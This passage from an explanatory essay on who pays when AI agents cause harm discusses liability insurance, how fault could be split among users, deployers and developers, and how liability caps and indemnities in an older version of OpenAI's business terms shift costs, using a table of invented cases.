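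If everyone who ran an agent with public accounts had to hold liability insurance, an injured person could recover from the insurer even if the operator had no money. Insurers could also charge less for agents with sensible limits. But insurers usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, which is the main problem here, and an anonymous operator is unlikely to buy a policy. Policies would also be hard to price, because a fault in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week, whereas car crashes are mostly independent of each other.

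A combination of rules seems more sensible than any single one. The user should pay for deliberate misuse, the deployer for harm that reasonable limits would have prevented, and the developer for defects in the model that neither of them could have found. Insurance could cover the remaining accidents. A victim of an untraceable user would still get little compensation unless a deployer or developer was also at fault.

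### How contracts move the cost

Whatever a court decides about a victim's claim, the companies' contracts may shift the cost between them. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, limited each side's total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses). The customer had to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customer's application, input or breach of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI had to indemnify the customer only against claims that OpenAI's services infringed intellectual property.

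Suppose the wholesaler had paid OpenAI $6,000 over the past year under those terms, and something went wrong that cost $150,000.

| What happened (invented cases) | OpenAI pays | The wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of contract caused the wholesaler's own loss | At most $6,000 | At least $144,000 |
| A stranger won damages from OpenAI over the wholesaler's agent | Nothing, after the indemnity | $150,000 and legal costs |
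| A publisher won damages from the wholesaler because the model infringed its copyright | $150,000 | Nothing, unless an exception applied |

The first row assumes no gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Even to recover $6,000, the wholesaler would have to prove a breach, and OpenAI had promised little beyond a service that matched its documentation. The cap didn't apply to the indemnity in the second row, so the wholesaler could owe OpenAI an unlimited amount for somebody else's losses, even though it could recover very little from OpenAI for its own. As written, the indemnity applied even if the model was partly at fault, though a court might refuse to enforce it in an extreme case.

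Caps of this kind seem to be common. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that found the standard limit in suppliers' contracts is 12 months of fees. The developer's best argument for a cap is that it can't price a service at $500 a month if one customer's use could cost it millions, while the deployer knows what the agent will be used for and can restrict it. That argument works for a refund agent with a daily limit, but it is much weaker for a flaw in the model that no deployer could have found.

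A cap doesn't affect a stranger who never agreed to it. If a stalker used the wholesaler's agent to find somebody's address, the victim could sue the wholesaler, the developer or both for the full loss, but would have to prove fault or a defect to win against either. If the developer lost, it could demand the money from the wholesaler under the indemnity. But if the claim bankrupted the wholesaler, the developer would have to bear whatever it couldn't recover.
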